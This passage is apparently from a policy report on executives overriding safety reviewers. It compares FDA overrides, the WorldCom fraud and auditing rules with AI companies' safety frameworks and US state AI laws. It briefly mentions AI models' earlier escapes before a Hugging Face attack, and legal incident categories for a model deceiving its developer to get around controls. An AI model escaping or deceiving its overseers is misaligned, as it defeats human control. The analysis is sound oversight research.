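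The published file on eteplirsen was incomplete. A journalist had to sue before the FDA released an email containing further accusations against Woodcock by John Jenkins, who ran the office above Unger's. Jenkins wrote that she had often spoken privately with Sarepta and, to his knowledge, had not recorded the substance of those conversations as the rules required, according to Undark's *FDA Documents Reveal Depths of Internal Rancor Over Drug’s Approval Process*. He had opposed the approval, and Woodcock declined to discuss the correspondence on the record. The official who makes a decision chooses which reasons to give in the memorandum, so outsiders also need the objectors' papers and a log of contacts with the company.

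Some reviewers first saw key parts of Woodcock's reasoning in her draft memorandum and had only a few days to respond. One reviewer knew the research she cited very well but offered no comments, believing that Woodcock had already decided. If AI companies keep similar records, as some proposals recommend, their reviewers should finish their assessments before the chief executive announces a preference.

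### Overrides under political pressure

Marks left the FDA under pressure in March 2025, after clashing with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., over vaccines. His successor, Vinay Prasad, soon overruled reviewers in the opposite direction. In May he restricted new Covid-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna to older people and those at higher risk, although the reviewers had supported wider use. He too signed memoranda, which the FDA published.

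The practice therefore survived a change of leadership and a reversal of policy. But a signed memorandum does not guarantee that the decision was independent, since an official can give scientific reasons for a choice that political leaders wanted. Outsiders can at least check those reasons against the reviewers'.

The FDA leaves less of a written record when it turns an application away at the start, before its staff have written full reviews. Early in 2026 the agency refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine but later took up the application. In June, agency scientists described shortcomings in the data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). According to headlines collected in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*, the outside advisers then supported the vaccine unanimously, and Prasad has since left the agency again.

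The commissioner, whom the president nominates, still makes the final decision on an appeal against a centre director. The White House withdrew its latest nominee, Heidi Overton, in November 2026 (Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). A reviewer who distrusts a politically chosen commissioner would have even more reason to want the independent panel that Califf declined to appoint.

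The eteplirsen precedent has not forced the FDA to approve every Duchenne treatment. In July 2026 outside advisers found that another company, Capricor, had not proved that its cell therapy helped patients with heart disease caused by Duchenne (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). In November the FDA rejected the therapy for the second time and publicly accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

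## Auditing rules that assume managers will override controls

FDA officials who overrule the agency's reviewers sign a memorandum giving their reasons, but an executive who wants to falsify a company's accounts will try to leave no such record. Auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's published accounts, must therefore look for *management override*, in which managers bypass the company's own financial controls. They must do this at every company, even if they suspect nobody.

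Financial controls often rely on separation of duties. One employee requests a payment, another approves it and a third records it, so a thief would need help. But all three may work for the same executive, who can order them to make a false entry. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American auditing standard on fraud, requires auditors to allow for the possibility that managers are overriding controls that appear to work well.

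Auditors should not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest. According to the standard, otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure, and they may tell themselves that they will correct a false figure when business improves. Testing every company also lets an auditor ask for evidence without accusing anyone.

### How WorldCom turned a loss into a profit

Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive of WorldCom, a large American telephone company, kept promising investors double-digit growth after the industry went into a slump. Three directors who joined the board after the fraud came to light identified more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries made between 1999 and 2002 (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003, *Report of Investigation*).

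WorldCom's largest expense was *line costs*, the cost of carrying calls and data. The company consistently reported them at about 42% of revenue, when the true figure typically exceeded 50%. At first, finance staff hid the difference by drawing on money set aside for future bills. By the end of 2000 they had nearly used it up. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, then had them record some line costs as assets.

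A company normally subtracts a running cost from its profit in the year it occurs. If it buys something that lasts, it records an asset and spreads the cost over several years. A $100 million cable that lasts 20 years reduces profit by $5 million a year. If the company treats a $100 million running cost the same way, it has still spent the money, but its profit for that year looks $95 million higher than it should.

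WorldCom did this with $560 million of line costs in the second quarter of 2001:

| Second quarter of 2001, before tax | Correct treatment | As WorldCom reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Result before these line costs | $159 million profit | $159 million profit |
| Line costs subtracted | $560 million | $0 |
| Final result | $401 million loss | $159 million profit |

An accountant made the entry on 17 July, more than two weeks after the quarter had ended, and moved the money into an account for unfinished construction projects. A year earlier, two of Sullivan's subordinates, David Myers and Buddy Yates, had rejected a suggestion to treat line costs this way, because they could find no support for it in accounting rules.

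Several departments had to adjust their records to match, and some employees refused. In early 2002 the department that tracked WorldCom's property refused to make the latest entry, so an accountant elsewhere made it. A manager in another department twice refused to include the false figures in a report. Both times his boss included them instead, and the second time the boss feared that losing his job would endanger his immigration status. Separation of duties gave these employees a chance to refuse, but the executives still found others to make the changes.

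The employees also had nowhere safe to object. They understood that the internal auditors reported to Sullivan. Beresford and colleagues learned of only two complaints about unethical accounting that reached human resources. WorldCom acted on neither, and both employees left soon afterwards.

The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, relied heavily on WorldCom's controls instead of testing large numbers of entries. WorldCom repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to its computerised ledger, and Andersen did not report the refusals to the *audit committee*, the directors responsible for overseeing the accounts. The committee met for as little as three to five hours a year. When Andersen planned to examine the construction accounts, WorldCom staff moved the false assets elsewhere, apparently to hide them.

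### How the internal auditors found the entries

Cynthia Cooper led WorldCom's internal auditors, employees who check the company's own operations. In late May 2002 her team began an audit of spending on assets. A finance director told them that some of the spending was "prepaid capacity", which he said he did not understand. It came to about $800 million a quarter. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but she continued.

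Gene Morse, a manager who worked for Cooper, got access to the system that recorded accounting entries. He quickly found the first false entry because it was for a large, round amount. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague questioned the accountant who had made an entry. She sent them to Yates, who sent them to Myers. Myers acknowledged that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

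Cooper had already told Max Bobbitt, a director, and Farrell Malone of KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait before informing the audit committee, but Bobbitt refused. On 20 June Sullivan argued to the committee that WorldCom could postpone the costs until its unused network capacity brought in revenue. Some people without accounting training found this reasonable, but Malone rejected it, and Andersen agreed with Malone four days later. The board fired Sullivan, and WorldCom disclosed the false entries on 25 June. It filed for bankruptcy within a month.

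Ebbers had resigned in April, and KPMG had no earlier approval of the accounts to defend, so Cooper faced less resistance than she would have a year before. The WorldCom directors also had an easier decision than OpenAI's did in 2023, because Cooper brought them entries that two accounting firms could check, while much of the case against Altman was second-hand.

The investigators found it harder to establish what Ebbers knew. Sullivan told Bobbitt that Ebbers had known roughly how much money they had moved, but the investigators could not interview Sullivan or Ebbers and had no direct evidence. A jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005. WorldCom published more than 300 pages of the investigators' findings, whereas the inquiry into Altman's firing produced no written report.

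### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It applies to companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States, and four of its requirements would have made WorldCom's fraud harder.

Chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify their company's quarterly and annual reports. The penalty for wilfully certifying a false report can reach $5 million and 20 years in prison, according to *SOX Compliance Requirements for Public Companies*. Certifying the reports gives executives more reason to ask where the numbers came from, and they cannot easily deny responsibility for the accounts later.

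The audit committee of a listed company must consist of independent directors. It hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, so the auditor depends less on the executives whose figures it checks. The committee must also give employees a confidential channel, which WorldCom's staff lacked, for raising concerns about the accounts.

Managers must assess the company's financial controls every year. At larger companies, Section 404(b) of the Act also requires the outside auditor to test the controls and give its own opinion on them.

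Finally, companies may not punish employees for reporting suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee fired for reporting can seek reinstatement and back pay. This protection mostly helps after the punishment, so an accountant who reports suspected fraud still risks a long dispute with the employer.

### The three tests for override

A control can pass its yearly test and fail the next day because an executive orders an exception, so auditors also have to examine the accounts for signs of override. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate auditors. The board's fraud standard includes three tests that auditors must run regardless of what they think of the managers.

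Auditors start with *journal entries*, the individual records that make up a company's accounts. They select some and look for supporting documents. Suspicious signs include a round number, a rarely used account, little explanation, a date after the period has ended, and an employee who does not normally make entries. WorldCom's $560 million entry was a round number, was made late, and had no proper support.

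Auditors also review estimates for bias by comparing last year's estimates with what happened. Suppose a company expects customers to leave $30 million of bills unpaid in a good year, and the true figure is $20 million. In a bad year it expects $20 million, and the true figure is $30 million. Either could be an honest mistake, but together they make profits look steadier than they were. An auditor who finds a pattern like this needs to look more closely at this year's estimates.

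In the remaining test, the auditor has to find out the business purpose of large, unusual transactions. A company might sell goods to a friendly firm just before the end of the year and buy them back just after, so that it appears to have met a sales target. The auditor reads the contract, checks that the right people approved it, and considers whether it makes sense apart from its effect on the accounts.

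These tests can find an entry that nobody mentioned, because the auditor selects entries from the whole ledger. Helen Toner, by contrast, had to know which approvals to ask for. The tests can still fail if several people give the auditor the same false explanation or forge the documents, since auditors are not trained to detect forgeries.

### What the revised ISA 240 changes

Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its revised fraud standard, ISA 240, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), covers financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk at every company because managers can override controls in unpredictable ways. Auditors run much the same three tests as American auditors, and must also get evidence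 that the list of journal entries they receive is complete, because a manager could leave out the false ones.

In its summary of the changes, the IAASB says auditors must now find out how a company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one. Before finishing an audit, they must reconsider whether they judged the fraud risks correctly and have enough evidence. They must also learn enough about every suspected fraud they identify to decide how it affects the audit, but they can then set aside trivial ones.

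The most visible change for investors is in the published audit reports of listed companies. If fraud was among the most important matters in the audit, the auditor must discuss it under a heading that clearly mentions fraud. This could help investors, unless auditors use the same cautious wording for every client. For a company whose financial year starts in January, the first audit under the new rules will cover 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

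### How often tips reveal fraud

The best-known figures on how companies discover fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audit 15%, and management review 13%. Employees provided 55% of the tips.

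Investigators named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, while 33% involved a lack of controls. The 19% covers more than management override, because investigators blamed overrides about as often when the fraudster was an ordinary employee as when it was an executive. But frauds by owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for frauds by employees, and typically lasted 23 months rather than eight.

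These figures cover only detected fraud. Each investigator reported the largest case they had recently worked on, and only if the investigation was finished and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The figures would therefore leave out any override that an executive successfully hid. Even if tips are the most common way of discovering fraud, they may fail to reveal most of it.

A tip also has to reach someone who can act on it. The ACFE found that 32% of whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or similar channel went first to their direct supervisor. At WorldCom, the supervisor was often the person who had asked for the accounting entry.

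### Whether the 2002 reforms were worth their cost

Most of the debate about the Act concerns Section 404(b), the auditor's test of controls. Smaller companies have long complained about its cost. Around 2006, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to government figures in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. Congress later exempted many small companies from the section.

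GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by Congress's auditors, found that larger companies pay more to comply but that the burden is proportionally heavier for smaller ones. In a sample of 96 companies, those subject to the auditor's test had costs 19% higher than exempt companies. The GAO cautions that this sample does not represent companies in general and that audit bills rarely list the cost of the test separately.

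The benefits are harder to measure because nobody can count the frauds that the Act prevented. In 2011 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, studied whether to exempt more mid-sized companies. Claims Journal (2011) reported that they found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that the section discourages companies from listing their shares, but acknowledged that passive investors, who do not study each company, rely on the Act's disclosures.

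The SEC has since proposed exempting more companies from the auditor's test of controls. According to a summary by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, opponents cite research by Ge, Koester and McVay suggesting that exempt companies may take longer to fix weak controls, and GAO evidence that they may have to correct their accounts more often. Exempt companies tend to be smaller, which could explain some of the difference. There is a reasonable case that the test improves controls, but this evidence does not show that it stops determined executives from overriding them.

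Under the proposal, managers at the newly exempt companies would still have to assess their own controls, as KPMG's *The 404(a) opportunity* points out. Those assessments may be enough to catch careless mistakes, but they are a poor safeguard against override because the managers would be judging whether the controls restrain them.

### What auditors have that AI safety reviewers lack

WorldCom's auditors could settle the argument with Sullivan because accountants had already agreed on what counts as an asset. Beresford and colleagues wrote that the question was "not even a close call". Accounting questions are not always so clear, and the investigators' advisers found another $1.1 billion of revenue entries that they could only call questionable. But they still knew which rules to apply and what documents to ask for.

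AI companies have no comparable standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In the dispute over GPT-4o's persuasion rating, OpenAI had written both the test and the threshold. Legislators can require outside auditors to check that an AI company's staff ran every promised test, that nobody altered the results, and that the right person approved the release. But a company could pass that audit with a dangerous model if its tests measured the wrong things.

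## What AI companies' own rules say about overruling a safety decision

Unlike auditors, safety reviewers at an AI company have to rely mostly on the company's own safety framework, which its leaders can interpret, set aside or replace. How much the framework helps reviewers depends on who may proceed against their advice and who must be told when that happens.

OpenAI and Anthropic answer both questions in some detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the rules of twelve companies and found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were much vaguer.

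### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's chief executive on releases, consists of staff who serve one-year terms. OpenAI's leaders choose the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group, and decide whether to reappoint members.

OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that the leaders can decide without waiting for its advice. This rule covers every decision, even though OpenAI already has a fast track for urgent cases, where deciding without advice would be sensible.

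OpenAI documents the reports that go to the group and the group's reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with highly sensitive details left out, and could therefore compare the advice with what the company did next. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail.

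But none of these rules requires the chief executive to acknowledge rejecting the group's advice or to answer it. A published justification could be accurate and still leave out the group's objection. FDA officials, by contrast, answered their reviewers' objections in published memoranda.

Outsiders know little about the group. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal chaired it and that OpenAI's framework did not name the members. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were unclear even to staff: "I could never really tell what we had promised." The right to request a summary is of little use to employees who do not know a review has taken place.

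The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, whose staff support this work, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. They may partly disagree about what counts as a team, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete more than a year earlier that several teams already shared the work.

### The committee that can halt a release

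The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, has more power than the staff group. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Altman as a member. That September, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter would chair the committee and that Altman had left it.

The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after obtaining 20 concessions, which lawyers call the restructuring agreements.

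Under these agreements, the committee belongs to the non-profit's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. The company's own directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity when deciding safety and security questions. If they follow this rule, they should give no weight to revenue like the $40 million in subscriptions that tempted Heron's chief executive.

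In September 2026 a group of critics, Not For Private Gain (2026), assessed whether OpenAI was keeping to the agreements. Staff at two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the report. They called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but judged that OpenAI was complying with the rule that lets the committee halt releases.

Their evidence was Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said the committee had delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that people outside OpenAI's management have held up a release. But it comes from the committee's chair, and the critics could not establish when or why the committee used its power. The lack of resistance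 could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

The committee is supposed to have a contractual right to approve OpenAI's actions on safety and security, but the company has not published the contract or explained how it defines "safety" and "security". The critics could not tell whether anyone told the committee about the models' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. They also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. Without staff, the members depend heavily on executives to tell them what to look at, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

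The critics went further and called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only its mission, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. The attack is good evidence of poor monitoring, but this argument is weaker because directors who considered only the mission could also have missed the warning signs.

### Two boards with nearly the same directors

When the critics wrote, every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director could support a launch at one meeting and have to consider halting it at another. On safety questions, both roles carry the same duty to the mission, so they do not conflict legally. But people are often reluctant to reverse a decision they helped make, and a company director spends much of the year on sales and investment.

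Business ties add to the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI profiles as a customer on its website.

The overlap also helps directors learn about the company's plans, because they attend its meetings. The agreements are meant to keep this benefit while adding some independence. Kolter may observe the company's board meetings, and OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have at least one other director who served only on the non-profit's board.

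OpenAI had not named that director by the time of the critics' report. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano. He will also join the Safety and Security Committee and be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI.

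Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement. It also gives the committee a specialist who can judge whether a test measures the right thing. Rosie Campbell thought the directors lacked that kind of experience after 2023. The committee still needs staff, because Christiano cannot read every test result himself.

### A veto over training runs

On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines that go further than its release rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task. Ideally, these documents would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear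 power.

The procedure includes a formal dissent report, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In it, a different member of staff looks for weaknesses in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team that wants to train the model must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

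If someone is asked to write the dissent, nobody has to volunteer to be the difficult colleague, and the objection is on file before the decision. The veto resembles the rocket launch poll much more than the Safety Advisory Group's advice does, because one refusal is enough. The Safety and Security Committee can read the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them.

OpenAI was still introducing the procedure for training runs when it published the guidelines. Once a model has finished training, an executive can still reject the reviewers' advice. The people with vetoes are also senior employees, who may find it hard to keep refusing a chief executive. An obvious next step would be to require the same dissent report and written response before a release.

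### Anthropic's officer, trust and complaints procedure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a safety official, shares in the decision on each risk report. If approval requires both the chief executive and the officer to agree, the officer can block it, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. But an officer who helps make a decision is less able to criticise it independently. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed the policy in force in 2025, could not tell whether Anthropic meant the officer to make decisions or to challenge them. Even so, Anthropic was the only company of the twelve that described such a post in detail.

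The 2025 policy had one of the strongest complaints procedures. Staff could report non-compliance to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic committed to protecting them from retaliation. They could take complaints about the officer to one or more directors. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in a way that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

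A complaint about the chief executive, however, would still have gone first to the person who shares the chief executive's decisions. If the two deciders hear every objection and approve a release by the proper steps, they have also complied with the policy, however poor their judgement. A procedure for reporting broken rules does not help an employee who thinks a permitted decision is reckless, and better drafting could not easily fix this. Anthropic's outside reviews had the same limit, since the reviewers checked roughly once a year whether the company had followed its procedures but did not assess the results.

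Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust on policy changes. It also sent the trust each deployment decision before acting on it, along with the report on safeguards and any feedback from inside or outside the company. A reviewer's objection could therefore reach people outside management before a launch. Anthropic did not need the trust's approval to launch, so the trust could respond only by asking questions or trying to persuade the company.

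The 2026 policy gives the trust and the board a veto only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on dangers that other developers already create. A veto makes sense there because executives under commercial pressure will be tempted to argue that a rival is doing something just as dangerous.

### Rewriting a rule in public

That provision came with a much larger change in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. The company withdrew the promise openly instead of keeping it and finding a reason why it did not apply to the next model. It argued that its competitors would carry on if it stopped alone.

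Changing a rule openly is better than quietly breaking it, because anyone can see which commitment was dropped and dispute the reason. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification, and argued that outsiders need changelogs and reasons to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Anthropic supplied both a changelog and its reasons.

Openness does not serve the purpose of the old promise, though. A company promises in advance to pause so that it will pause even when doing so hurts its business. If it can withdraw the promise then, reviewers cannot rely on it when they need it most. Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise, so the problem it cited was not new, although it may have hoped more of them would make the same commitment.

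Another objection, from Stelling and colleagues, is that rules that depend on what competitors do could lower standards across the industry. If one company drops a safeguard because a rival lacks it, a third can cite both. Anthropic's double approval makes this harder. OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's also helps, but it requires little if the rival has hardly any.

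xAI provides a more worrying example. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose scores on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why. A draft is not a binding rule, and xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly designed, but removing them just after a model had passed them gives outsiders a good reason to ask.

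OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the opposite problem, in which practice changed but the rule did not. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking abilities until it has specified suitable safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. But the April 2025 version was still in place on 1 September, when OpenAI cleared Astra for release.

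Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards instead of following standards set in advance. OpenAI slowed its work and described Astra's safeguards publicly, and the rule does not specify where to publish them, so it may have complied with the letter of the rule. OpenAI also said the new measures were part of a broader tightening and not just a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The criticism is still a good one, because the people deciding what counted as safe enough had a model waiting for release.

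The two companies also differ in who can change the rules. Anthropic's board has the final say on amendments. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which the leaders can reject like any other. The procedure for the Frontier Governance Framework is stricter, since OpenAI must present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days.

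California can fine OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. For instance, it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and under it the company "may" consult outside experts. Before that criticism, when it published the new framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Companies often hold themselves to more than the law requires, but a leader who wants to loosen a safeguard will find it easier to override a voluntary rule than one the state can enforce.

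### Who can overrule whom

The table compares the five companies' rules. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely on the 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues. In those entries, "none described" means that Stelling and colleagues mention no such provision.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Recording or publishing an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
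| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Non-profit's board, including its Safety and Security Committee | Records the group's advice and publishes reasons for major releases, but need not answer rejected advice |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, when a risk report needs their approval | Publishes risk reports and informs the board and trust |
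| Google DeepMind | Outside experts, if the company chooses | Not clearly identified | None described | None described |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines, and outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | None described | None described |
| xAI | Not clearly identified | Not clearly identified | None described | None described |

Google DeepMind says "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to its framework, but does not say whether they can overrule anyone or only advise. The company aims to tell governments if a model crosses one of its thresholds and poses a serious risk to public safety. Because that notice depends on how dangerous the model is, governments would not necessarily learn from it that executives had rejected their reviewers' advice.

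### How the frameworks scored on governance

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the people who do this work. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than promises to "consider" something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

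These are the governance results that bear most directly on overrides:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules for release decisions | 75% | 75% | At least 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People who challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
| Risk committee of the board | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
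| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Outside audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **All governance criteria** | **49%** | **35%** | **12%** | **15%** | **16%** |

A company can explain clearly who makes release decisions without giving anyone the power to stop that person. Meta, for example, scored as well as Anthropic and OpenAI on how it makes release decisions, but only 15% for governance overall.

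The median governance score for the twelve companies was 20%. A company that copied the best governance rule from each of the others would score 75%, and the gap between typical and best practice was wider for governance than for any other part of the assessment. Companies may need new science to measure a model's dangers, but they could appoint a risk officer or set up a board committee by copying a competitor.

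The scores measure what companies wrote down, which can differ greatly from what they do. xAI received 50% for its risk culture, partly because it wrote that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Yet after committing to share its test results, it released Grok 4 without the usual safety document. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that their scores involve judgement. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came second on governance with 38%.

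An outside evaluator could help close the gap between a company's rules and its conduct, but only if the company cannot edit or suppress the findings. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to do so.

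## Laws and proposals that give outsiders a part in AI release decisions

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of Illinois's main duties begin a year later. The framework rules cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each law makes it riskier for an executive to override a check in secret, but none lets officials block a model because they think it is dangerous.

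### What California's law does to an override

California's SB 53 requires a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The requirement to "comply with" the framework matters most for overrides. A company that ignored its framework used to break only a promise, but now the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

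Under SB 53, a company still largely chooses what to promise in its framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews test results and safeguards when deciding on a release, and what "internal governance practices" ensure that staff follow the rules. The law does not require separation of duties or a written answer to objectors. If a framework lets the chief executive decide without waiting for the reviewers' advice, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, a chief executive who does so has complied. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, because a framework with fewer commitments is easier to comply with.

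Companies can also change their rules fairly easily. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a chief executive could apparently loosen a requirement, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

SB 53 also prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether the company follows its framework, unless the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds. This covers a public claim that a model passed every test, but probably not a private remark between executives, such as Altman's alleged claim that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review.

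SB 53's whistleblower rules may do the most to expose informal overrides. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of the most serious incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own manager. Someone who reports a skipped test needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and does not have to show that the model is dangerous. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 does not protect people who go to the press.

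SB 53 also makes it easier to prove the kind of retaliation Boeing's certifiers feared. Once an employee shows that illegal retaliation contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can bring retaliation cases themselves.

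Large companies must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who files one gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in a report. This gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive, but a quarterly report could reach them long after a release.

Incident reports are less useful for detecting overrides, because an executive can release an untested model without causing a reportable incident. Companies must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most definitions of such an incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases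 catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

### New York's stricter wording and Illinois's audits

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's text, but it requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, not just how it "approaches" the subject. This wording could make a vague framework easier to challenge. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

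A large company must file a disclosure statement with that office before it develops or releases a model in New York. This is weaker than a licensing requirement, because the Act mainly requires the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not require test results. The Act also has no section on whistleblowers, so it gives safety staff no new protection if they expose an override.

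California's lawmakers had planned to require independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that New York's law also lost its audit requirement. Illinois kept audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), under which both the duty to follow a framework and the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028.

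The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The audit report must describe "material deviations" from the law's requirements, with "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". One of those requirements is that the company comply with its framework, so the report should include any override that broke the framework and the reason for it. The auditor must also assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff in charge, and could use this to examine whether a risk officer had the power to refuse a release. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

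This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a published record of overrides, but the record could be published a year after the release. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, whereas under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act independent directors hire the auditor of a listed company's accounts. The audits confirm only that companies comply "with their own standards", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

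### If Heron's company skips a test

Suppose the invented company behind Heron promises in its framework to test every model's hacking ability before release. On Friday 4 February 2028, the test is unfinished. The chief executive tells staff to skip it and releases Heron in all three states. In its public report on the model, the company says it completed every required test.

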